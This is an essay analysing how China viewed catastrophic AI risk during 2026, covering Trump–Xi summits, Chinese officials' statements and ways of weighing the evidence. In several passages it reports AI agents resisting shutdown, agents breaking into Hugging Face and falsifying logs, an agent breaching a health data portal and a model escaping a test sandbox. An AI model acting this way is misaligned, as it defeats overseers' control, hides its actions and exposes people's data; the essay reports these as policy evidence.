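In 2026 American politicians again took up the question of China's attitude to AI risk, which mainly specialists had followed the year before. On 29 April Senator Bernie Sanders held a public panel on the existential threat of AI and the need for international cooperation, with Yi Zeng and Xue Lan among the speakers. MIRI quotes Yi as saying that people had no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence from bringing "catastrophic risk to humans". Xue said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

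An American who proposes a rule for AI companies often hears that China would not follow it. Nathan Labenz, on his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, calls this the "but China" objection and loosely estimates that it ends half of American arguments over AI policy. The two Chinese experts on a senator's panel were good evidence that some people in China were worried, but they could not settle doubts about whether the Chinese government would hold back, because neither speaks for it. Yi had also expressed his views before. In 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that AI might cause human extinction and signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

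### From the Beijing summit to Xi's speech in Shanghai

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and after he met Xi the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Biden's officials had held talks with China in Geneva two years earlier, but the agreement was a change for Trump's administration, because his advisers had spent 2025 saying that fears of an AI catastrophe were exaggerated.

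During the visit, Kyle Chan said on The New York Times podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that it was hard to call the contest a race when American and Chinese goals for AI were so different. The episode brought this argument to a much larger audience than his articles had reached. It also covered Chinese views of America's fixation on AGI and the case for tighter chip controls.

MIRI published a collection of "promising signals" from China in April and revised it in July. The revision shows how much the public evidence had changed in three months. In April, the most direct evidence on Xi's view of the wider danger was a Western magazine's interpretation, a passage in which The Economist read the 2024 Third Plenum as a sign that he took the "doomers" seriously. In July, MIRI dropped that passage and opened with Xi's own words.

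At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said that, with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. In 2024, Matt Sheehan had to infer the leadership's concerns from the position of one clause in a Party document, and could not tell whether they included loss of control, which Xi now mentioned explicitly.

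This is stronger evidence of the leadership's concern, though it has the usual weakness of speeches at that conference. Xi was also proposing a global framework for governing AI, and a country that wants to lead that effort has reason to describe the danger in terms that others will accept. MIRI introduces the quotation by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which is slightly stronger than his quoted words.

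Apart from Xi's speech and the Sanders panel, all the entries in the July edition date from 2025 or earlier. MIRI was collecting statements that showed China wanted to coordinate, so it left out contrary evidence, such as China's lack of binding rules on catastrophic risk. Several of the officials it quotes wanted coordination to take place within the United Nations. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to endorsing restraint when he warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", but no official in the collection offered to slow Chinese AI development.

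### Sheehan's proposal for safety in parallel

A week after Xi's speech, Sheehan (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He thought that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably impossible for the time being, but that each government could reduce the risks from its own AI because doing so served its national security, whatever the other did. This policy did not depend on knowing what Xi feared.

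The first of two purposes for talks would be to make AI systems in both countries safer, for example by sharing ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Sharing such tests is risky because a method for detecting a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan argued that the safety benefit should far exceed the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he wrote, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would still have to argue about each technique. If the details seemed too risky to share, they could discuss general approaches to testing instead.

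The second purpose was for each side to learn what the other was doing. Without that information, he argued, leaders in both countries would assume the other side had abandoned safety to win the race. Talks would not show whether Chinese officials were telling the truth, but an American expert who questioned them at length could often tell whether they had thought seriously about a risk and worked on protections against it. This is a sensible use of a dialogue, but it tests what officials understand more than what their government intends, since a well-briefed official could discuss loss of control intelligently while his government did little about it. Sheehan accepted that such talks would not guarantee action.

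He also thought Americans could learn from Chinese regulation, which had produced mandatory registration and testing of models without dramatically slowing innovation. The early rules were meant to control information, but regulators had since applied the same methods to labelling AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). He did not want the United States to copy the parts that conflicted with free speech.

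His firmest condition was that the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offered more safety work only in return for looser export controls on chips. He wrote that a reluctant concession would not produce sustained work on a difficult problem. This condition let American negotiators act on their doubts about Chinese sincerity without settling them first.

The proposal's weak point is its assumption that each government will see enough benefit in safety to pursue it while racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that the fear of falling behind would overcome such restraint. Sheehan acknowledged that his approach might prove insufficient but said governments had to start somewhere. By the summer of 2026, Sheehan, the specialist who had made the fullest case that China was concerned about AI risk, was recommending only limited cooperation.

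### Amodei's call and Beijing's answer

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to coordinate the speed of development. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside the companies, coordinating within the industry and then seeking cooperation between countries. Amodei had argued for years that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China, and he still held that view. According to Lim (2026), *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, he described AI development in the essay as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments.

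Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, thought he was dismissing a coordinated slowdown, and reported that Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lim concluded that Beijing was willing to deal with AI's risks but wanted an equal say in setting the standards.

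Guo's sentence supports Lim's interpretation at least as well as Lee's. "Fearmongering" could mean exaggerating the dangers of AI or the danger from China, and the words about confrontation and competition suggest that he at least partly meant the second. A government that feared losing control of AI could still refuse a plan from an American executive who regarded it as an authoritarian rival. But a slowdown plan from Beijing would have been strong evidence that it objected only to the American terms, and Beijing did not respond with one.

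Beijing's refusal also counts, though only moderately, against the suspicion that China's talk about safety is positioning meant to delay its competitors. A country that mainly wanted time to catch up might have welcomed an American proposal to slow down. But this proposal might not have given China much time, because Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead and a coordinated slowdown could also have restricted Chinese companies.

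Trump also opposed restraint. Lee reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Chinese state media, by contrast, treated the idea of a slowdown as a weapon against China.

### The minister's essay and the risk report

The same weekend as Amodei's essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own in Cybersecurity Magazine, which is affiliated with the internet regulator. Chen's ministry handles foreign espionage and protects the Party's rule at home. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that Chen described six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime.

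Chen began with that threat. According to Lee, Chen warned that hostile forces could use automated accounts and synthetic audio and video to conduct "public-opinion warfare", and that a convincing fake involving a senior leader might spread quickly and cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more Chinese-made technology, but not slower development.

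A signed article for a domestic professional readership is good evidence of what Chen's ministry puts first, but weaker evidence of what the whole leadership fears, since the head of any security service is likely to start with hostile foreigners. Nor does it show that China has no scientists working on loss of control, just as an American intelligence chief's article about foreign propaganda would not show that about the United States.

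Another Chinese text from September, a frontier risk report linked to the same regulator, gave a very different impression. It covered a catastrophic loss of control and, as Sacks points out, could at first glance pass for an American or European memo on AI safety. The report called for testing before release, continued monitoring and verification of systems' safety, and other technical measures.

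The report supplemented a new AI safety framework from China's main standards body. Sacks says the framework was meant to deal with recent incidents, including AI agents that resisted attempts to shut them down. This went beyond the 2025 framework, which recommended emergency shutdown mechanisms but discussed control mainly as a matter of keeping people in charge of decisions. But Sacks mentions no new legal duty to test for loss of control, so the two documents are better evidence of what officials were thinking about than of what companies had to do.

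Bodies connected to the internet regulator published both the essay and the report within a month, so one cannot simply assign political control to one part of the Chinese state and catastrophic risk to another. An observer who had read only Chen's essay would have concluded that *anquan* still meant the Party's security, though the report raised concerns familiar from the Bletchley Park summit.

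### What the Washington summit produced

Xi visited Washington in the last week of September. Before the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big subject, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. During the visit, Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse of AI and repeated that it must stay under human control.

The results were modest. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was due to hold its next meeting by November. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name did not limit the dialogue to systems more capable than people. Neither government agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards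 that he still intended to outpace China.

The incident channel was the most practical result, but the two governments had not made clear what would count as an incident or what they would tell each other. VOA, the American government broadcaster, asked several specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that either government might send an alert if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that an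 incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

Two governments can want such a channel without sharing a view of superintelligence, as long as each believes that an accident is possible and that the other might mistake it for an attack. The channel is therefore decent evidence that Beijing took AI accidents between states seriously, as Chinese officials had told Gregory Allen in 2018. It is much weaker evidence that they feared people might permanently lose control of AI. The channel would also be of little use if officials concealed an accident, as critics of the Bletchley invitation had expected China to do. Triolo's condition of mandatory reporting at home deals with part of this problem, but a government can still decide not to pass on a report it receives.

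### Different conclusions from the same events

The September news coverage could leave readers with opposite impressions. A Reuters article in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times had a headline about China preparing for AI to escape human control. On 28 September The Straits Times carried Lily Kuo's New York Times article under the title *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Kuo wrote that while computer scientists in Silicon Valley had nightmares about an AI nobody could stop, Beijing could simply pull the plug, shut down the internet and detain the people responsible.

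The two headlines are compatible. Chinese officials can prepare for rogue AI and still distrust American warnings about it, particularly when the warnings come with a request to slow down. If Chinese leaders are as confident as Kuo described in their power to shut AI systems down, though, they may take the risk seriously and still underestimate it. A state with extensive power over companies and networks can probably shut down a misbehaving system faster than a more open state can, if officials know about the system and it runs on machines they control. That power would help much less against an agent that hid its activity or had already copied itself abroad.

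Lee gave the most developed explanation of how China could warn about AI and still refuse to slow down. She works at the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after the national security commission he had chaired closed. She argued that Americans were debating safety against speed, or how quickly to improve models before anyone could test and secure them. She saw the main debate in China as one between control and speed, because officials wanted AI to spread quickly through the economy but worried that this would weaken the Party's control over information, data and social order.

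Lee matched these priorities to parts of the bureaucracy. The Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator stood for control. The main economic planning agency and the industry ministry stood for speed, because they had to carry out the AI+ initiative, under which the use of AI agents and new smart devices is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Local officials also wanted to build data centres and show that people in their areas were using AI. Lee acknowledged that the division was imperfect. For example, the industry ministry had helped issue the rules on labelling AI content, and the internet regulator supervised those who wrote the AI safety framework.

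Lee acknowledged that some Chinese experts worried about catastrophic risk. The science ministry had helped to issue rules on ethics reviews, and the Shanghai AI Lab had written a framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, so a Chinese company that publishes no tests may still have run some. But Lee thought these experts had much less power than the security and industrial agencies. Developers usually worried most urgently that politically sensitive output would break the rules and damage future business, which made more distant dangers hard to prioritise.

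This is a strong version of the different-concerns reading, and it explains the events of September better than either the view that China shared Western fears or the view that it was pretending to. Its main weakness is that it infers leaders' concerns largely from which agencies have power. Xi had spoken of loss of control in July, and if he decided it was urgent, agencies that now gave it little attention would have to change. Lee also asked whose control Xi meant by "human control", an ambiguity that dates back to the 2021 norms.

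Sacks agreed that the Party's control was central, and cited Chen's essay as evidence. But she thought people who saw Chinese AI policy only in terms of state security were missing the variety of views in China, and that some Americans used this picture to block new safeguards at home. In her article, published the week of the leaders' November meeting, she argued that the United States could not set international standards while hiding behind the mistaken belief that China had no interest in AI safety.

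Much of her evidence concerned ordinary harms. When she visited China that summer, many companies told her they were worried about complying with a new regulation on companion chatbots, which can lead users to harm themselves. Some had removed their agents from app stores to avoid breaking it. In September the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems could be liable for injury or damage to property. Academics linked to the government had proposed going further and making AI providers prove that they were not responsible for a harm.

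These examples refute the claim that China regulates AI only to censor it, but they are not evidence of concern about catastrophe. Sacks also noted that Chinese rules often follow incidents, because the Party needs to appear responsive to the public. When taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's self-driving cars, for instance, the leadership took notice of the threat to drivers' jobs. A government that works this way can act quickly on harms people have already seen, but it may act too late on a loss of control over AI unless smaller failures, such as agents resisting shutdown, give it enough warning.

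Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, was less interested in what China believed. He thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. Cooperation was difficult because the United States was ahead in AI but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. If he was right, better evidence of Chinese concern would not by itself have produced a stronger agreement.

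Jeffrey Prescott was more impatient. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary on one of the year's Trump–Xi summits, he suggested that people might remember the meeting as a "fatal blunder" because Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had all chosen ceremony over action. He spread the blame more evenly than most American critics had. Trump had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI where it was, so a Chinese refusal cannot be the only reason that meeting produced no restraint.

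### What changed in Bessent's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had the most responsibility for the American side of the talks. On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. This was an extreme expression of Washington's anxiety about losing, which Zilan Qian has described. About ten days later, Bessent met Chinese officials before the summit and concentrated on the incident channel.

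On 10 November Bessent explained the policy at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. The Treasury released his prepared text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes him as saying that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple". A Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), gives more detail on his remarks about AI. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology.

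These were close to the exchanges that Sheehan had proposed in July, though nothing in the reported remarks suggests that Bessent took the idea from him. Bessent also told the audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. He wanted the United States to cooperate with China on particular risks and still win.

Bessent's position therefore changed mainly in emphasis and practical policy between September and November. He was already negotiating the channel in the month he gave his starkest warning about losing, so he had not abandoned one belief for the other. His job is part of the explanation. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes him as the lead American official on maintaining relations with China, and he had worked with Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue. With several Trump–Xi meetings planned for the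 year, he needed subjects the two governments could agree on.

Events had also made the danger less theoretical. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, and that an OpenAI agent had later breached an Australian government health data portal. Because those systems were American, Washington could want an incident channel without having learned anything new about China. The incidents also fitted the expectation Graham Webster had heard in Shanghai in 2025, that the dangers would appear first in American models. In his reported remarks, Bessent never credited a Chinese speech, essay or safety framework with changing his mind.

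### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule. The Treasury, under Bessent, was also leading the talks with China on AI risk that month.

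Xi raised AI anyway. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), repeating the state news agency's account, quotes him as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure that it "always remains under human control". According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be positive to have at least minimal safety measures. Asked what minimal measures would be, he said they had not discussed definitions. This was a little warmer than his wish in September to leave everything as it was, but it committed neither country to anything.

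Bessent was more definite the next day. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both governments understood the agreement this way, it went well beyond the 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also have constrained an army that formally aimed to use AI in warfare. Lee had found little in the army's public doctrine to suggest that anyone there wanted restraint.

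The military pledge warrants caution because the claim rests on Bessent's description of a private conversation, and Xi's reported words on AI were about human control in general. Each army could decide which operations count as "major", and "involved" could describe a commander who chooses every target or one who presses a button at the start. In the same interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models people were using in cyberattacks.

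It is also unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue met by its November deadline. Before the summit, Sam Bresnick of CSET had set a low standard for success, asking only that the two countries begin discussing how each saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a major breakthrough. But when Bessent described the results on his return, neither Reuters nor Bloomberg (in a report carried by Mint) quoted him on a session of the dialogue or any exchange of testing methods. By contrast, the new US-China Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The consultant George Chen told the newspaper that it was easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

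The timing of the chip rule gives some indication of China's motives. If Beijing had offered to talk about AI safety only in exchange for chips, the rule gave it a good reason to withdraw the offer that week. Xi instead repeated the offer, but he also had a good reason to stay friendly. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought Beijing needed its relationship with Trump to prevent further export controls. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expected to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

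## How much the Chinese evidence could show

In early December 2026, about two weeks after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the computer scientist Gao Wen told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI and co-written the 2021 paper warning that runaway self-improvement in AI would end in catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures. Western observers could cite him in support of any of the four readings of China, depending on which of these facts they chose.

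Much of what Chinese scientists, officials and companies said and did between 2017 and 2026 was about equally likely under several readings of China's attitude to AI risk, so it was weak evidence for any one of them.

### What Gao Wen's record shows about the leadership

Sheehan drew attention to the 2021 paper because of Gao's standing, noting that he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. The session does not show that Gao warned the leadership about a catastrophe. It took place on 31 October 2018, more than two years before the paper came out, and the official account, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English, mentions only that Gao explained the subject and offered opinions and suggestions. The text of his lecture is not public.

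Xi's reported remarks that day were mostly about development. He called AI a strategic technology and wanted China to gain the initiative in global competition over it. He spoke briefly about preventing AI's potential risks, keeping it *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and studying the legal, ethical and social issues. The official account does not record whether Gao raised the possibility of a catastrophe.

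Besides informing the leaders, study sessions help to send signals to lower officials, build consensus and improve the leaders' image, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina cites. CSET reports that the Politburo has held a session roughly every six weeks under Xi, always with an outside expert. It did not return to AI until April 2025, when the lecturer was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, as Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* reported. Gao is therefore no longer the only scientist to have briefed the Politburo on AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion of the second session among specialists, notes that the fullest public account was again a report by the state news agency.

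The 2021 paper may have reached officials by another route. Gao and his co-authors wrote it for a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project on AI *anquan* and China's independent control of the technology. It is not known who in government read it, if anyone did.

By July 2024 Gao was describing AGI as a distant possibility, but this is Sheehan's paraphrase, so "distant" could mean twenty years or a hundred. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, one of Gao's co-authors in 2021, has long expected AGI in about 2045, and someone with that forecast might well call it distant. Despite his doubts, Gao took part in a forum on frontier AI safety that Concordia AI hosted at the same Shanghai conference, as did Yoshua Bengio.

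The South China Morning Post reported Gao's December 2026 remarks, and outlets elsewhere repeated them. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the forum followed new essays by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. In the longer version on the Russian site 72news.ru, Gao said that "we" should not introduce restrictions that hold AI back merely because of one concern or another. But he did want restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

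That exception covers much of what the 2021 paper was about, and it brings Gao closer to Amodei than the headlines suggested. Amodei's new essay proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. Gao would restrict particular systems rather than slow that whole line of development. Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. A rule like Gao's, which applies only to such models, could therefore take effect too late. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, Xue also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun in the industry.

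Someone who thinks China dismisses the risk can quote "development is paramount", the remark about distant AGI, and the 2021 paper's complaint that Chinese researchers and companies were paying too little attention to the *anquan* of AGI. Someone who thinks China shares the concern can cite the same paper's warning that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" and the exception Gao made in Hong Kong. A sceptic who suspects that the stated concern is positioning could say that Gao was willing to warn of disaster in a journal and appear with Bengio, but put development first once Americans proposed something that might delay China. Someone who thinks China ranks the risks differently can quote the Hong Kong remarks in full.

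Gao need not have changed his mind or misled anybody, because a person can believe at the same time that AGI would be disastrous without safeguards, that it is decades away, and that governments should for now restrict only the systems that might escape control. The different-concerns reading therefore fits Gao best, but he is one adviser, and his views are not the Politburo's.

How much a Chinese scientist's words reveal about the leadership's views also depends on when he speaks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that prominent experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message when told to, but have considerable freedom while top-level policy is unsettled. In 2021 the leadership had no visible position on AGI, so Gao's paper probably reflected his own views and is weak evidence of theirs. By December 2026 the foreign ministry had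 responded to Amodei's first call for a slowdown by complaining of fearmongering, so Gao's remarks that month may be better evidence of the official line and worse evidence of his private fears. Some room for disagreement remained, though. In February the state newspaper China Daily had published an opinion article arguing that safety must be the first priority in developing superintelligence.

The texts of the two Politburo lectures would show only what the leaders heard. To learn what they concluded, outsiders would need something like an order to Chinese officials, not written for foreigners, that cited loss of control of AI as the reason to restrict something.

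### How much a signature is worth

Sheehan called China's signature at Bletchley Park significant but not definitive. The example below uses invented probabilities to show how far from definitive such an act can be.

Suppose an observer is 30 per cent confident that the Chinese leadership is seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Suppose also that a concerned leadership would sign a declaration on AI safety with probability 0.95, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.80, because signing requires little of it and secures a place in the talks. In 1,000 such cases, the leadership would be concerned in 300 and sign in 285 of them. It would be unconcerned in 700 and sign in 560 of them. The leadership is therefore concerned in 285 of the 845 cases in which it signs, or about 34 per cent, so the signature raises the observer's confidence by about four points.

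A refusal would have been more informative. Only 15 of the 300 concerned leaderships would refuse, compared with 140 of the 700 unconcerned ones, so the observer's confidence would fall to about 10 per cent. Beijing's willingness to sign therefore showed that people who had predicted it never would were wrong, but it was little evidence that Beijing was worried.

Each declaration multiplies the odds that the leadership is concerned by 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19. Five of them raise the odds from 3:7 to roughly even, which is a confidence of about 50 per cent. But this assumes that the acts are independent, meaning that once we know whether the leadership is concerned, its first signature doesn't help us predict whether it will sign again. China's record doesn't meet that condition. A single wish to have a say in international rules could explain Xi's initiative, the Bletchley signature,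 the Shanghai Declaration, the Paris statement and the 2025 Action Plan. If that wish settled the first decision and the other four followed automatically, all five would count as one act, and the observer's confidence would still be 34 per cent.

Now suppose an act involves a sacrifice, and a concerned leadership would perform it with probability 0.30 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.05. It would occur in 90 of the 300 concerned cases and 35 of the 700 others, so seeing it would raise the observer's confidence that the leadership is concerned from 30 to 72 per cent. Not seeing it would lower that confidence only to 24 per cent, because even a concerned leadership would usually decide against the act. The lack of such acts from China is therefore only weak evidence of indifference.

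The same acts leave people with different starting points far apart:

| Confidence at the start | After one declaration | After five independent declarations | After one costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 21% | 40% |
| 30% | 34% | 50% | 72% |
| 60% | 64% | 78% | 90% |

This may partly explain why well-informed Westerners could watch the same summits and still disagree. The example also oversimplifies by sorting leaderships into concerned and unconcerned. A leadership that feared accidents between armies or attacks on its networks, but not a permanent loss of human control, could belong in either group, depending on what the observer meant by catastrophe.

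Most of the Chinese acts that Westerners cite required little of China's leaders. On 15 September 2026, for instance, a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", and mentioned that the authorities had just released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). China's self-described counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes required little more of them. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as the culmination of years of strategic positioning by policy entrepreneurs, so the leaders mainly agreed to something that others had worked for.

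Other measures go further than a signature but fall short of a real sacrifice. In January 2025, according to Concordia AI, the standards body TC260 published a draft list of possible standards, including some on loss of control. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the main economic planning agency and the industry ministry jointly named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, they required developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI said would be the first in the world.

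Such rules impose costs on Chinese companies, but a government that doesn't fear catastrophe might also want them, because unreliable agents can damage a business or leave a network open to attack. If we guess that a concerned leadership would adopt them with probability 0.6 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.4, their adoption raises the observer's confidence that the leadership is concerned from 30 to about 39 per cent.

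Sheehan suggested a better way to judge in 2024, when he wrote that Chinese regulators might eventually require developers to test their models for certain frontier risks. Such a requirement would distinguish the readings only if failing a test blocked a model's release. An unconcerned government would seldom block a leading Chinese model for being able to evade its operators' control, especially while American companies were releasing their own. China has no comprehensive AI law, but Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, which could include such a rule.

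### Whether capability says anything about attitude

In July 2026, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* reported Stanford University figures that put the leading American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the leading Chinese one in March. The writer added that a country does not typically agree to slow down when competition is this close. This may be true, but it concerns a country's incentives rather than its fear of AI.

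A gap of 2.7 per cent would be about as likely under a concerned leadership as under an unconcerned one, so the observer in the illustrative example who started at 30 per cent should stay there. The same applies to DeepSeek's models of the previous year.

The chips a company can buy also affect how good its models are. In January 2026 senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu publicly warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up with the United States, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). They blamed a lack of resources and American export controls on chips. If Chinese models had stopped improving that year, a shortage of chips would have been at least as good an explanation as caution. However, one analyst suspected that the companies were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, so their warnings may have been self-interested.

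Research papers have told Western analysts more about China's aims than about its fears. For *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET's analysts searched Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, in Chinese and English, for work on technologies that might lead to AGI. Most of the papers were on routine applications, but enough were on such technologies for the analysts to conclude that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine. This does not settle how China saw the risks, because people can pursue AGI while thinking it dangerous. In a paper from the same period, Gao and his co-authors argued that AGI research should continue with safeguards, but that uncontrolled AGI would be catastrophic. Anthropic similarly builds frontier models while its chief executive calls for slower progress.

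A developer's response to discovering a dangerous ability is more revealing. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) at the UK AI Security Institute, according to researchers cited in the same report in The Standard. American models had escaped from tests too, so the breach doesn't show that Moonshot was unusually careless. If a Chinese company learned of such a result before release and gave up sales by withholding the model until it had fixed the problem, that would be direct evidence of the company's concern, and of the state's if regulators had ordered the delay. If the company released the model unchanged and regulators who knew of the result allowed it, that would be strong evidence against concern on either's part.

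### Concern that comes from Western texts

Gao and his co-authors drew a good deal on Western writers. They used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's four approaches to giving a machine safe motives and his idea of the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system obeys people only until it is strong enough not to. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also found that the group's account of the sources of risk roughly matched an earlier Western one, and that some of the group's reasoning was confused. For example, they recommended evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way of giving AI human values, but wrote in the next paragraph that reproducing the way people acquired those values would be extremely difficult.

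If a Chinese scientist fears AI because he has read Bostrom, his fear is not independent evidence that the danger is real, but it may still be sincere. Many Western researchers and officials also took the idea from someone else's book. Outside observers have difficulty telling whether a Chinese writer accepts a Western argument or is only passing it on.

The best data on this come from Calvin Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the study during a fellowship at GovAI. He found six articles on *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter each other from building superintelligence, and 13 on Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.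 He found more than 20 each on the scenario *AI 2027* and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more.

Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' claims. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for *AI 2027* and 18 per cent for *The Adolescence of Technology*. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay without the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thought individual contributors and editors had probably made these choices without state instruction, because the original essays were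 freely available and some Chinese articles discussed China directly.

Duff described the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and concluded that Chinese developers were less likely to build advanced systems while naive about loss of control. His figures are good evidence that many people in China's technology world have encountered the argument. They are much weaker evidence of concern, because a writer can summarize an argument neutrally without agreeing with it, and a reader may open a page only out of curiosity. *Situational Awareness* got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund.

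The sample also includes only sources that discussed one of the four essays, so the study can't show how much Chinese writing about AI ignores or rejects catastrophic risk. It also reveals little about the leadership, since the only state-affiliated bodies Duff found discussing the essays were one news outlet, which picked up two of them, and one think tank. He suggested that technology commentators may influence policymakers, citing Sheehan's research on how China makes AI rules, but did not trace a case in which they had. The study is not fully independent of earlier Western work either, because Oliver Guest, who proposed and supervised it, had co-written the 2025 study of China's AI safety association with Scott Singer.

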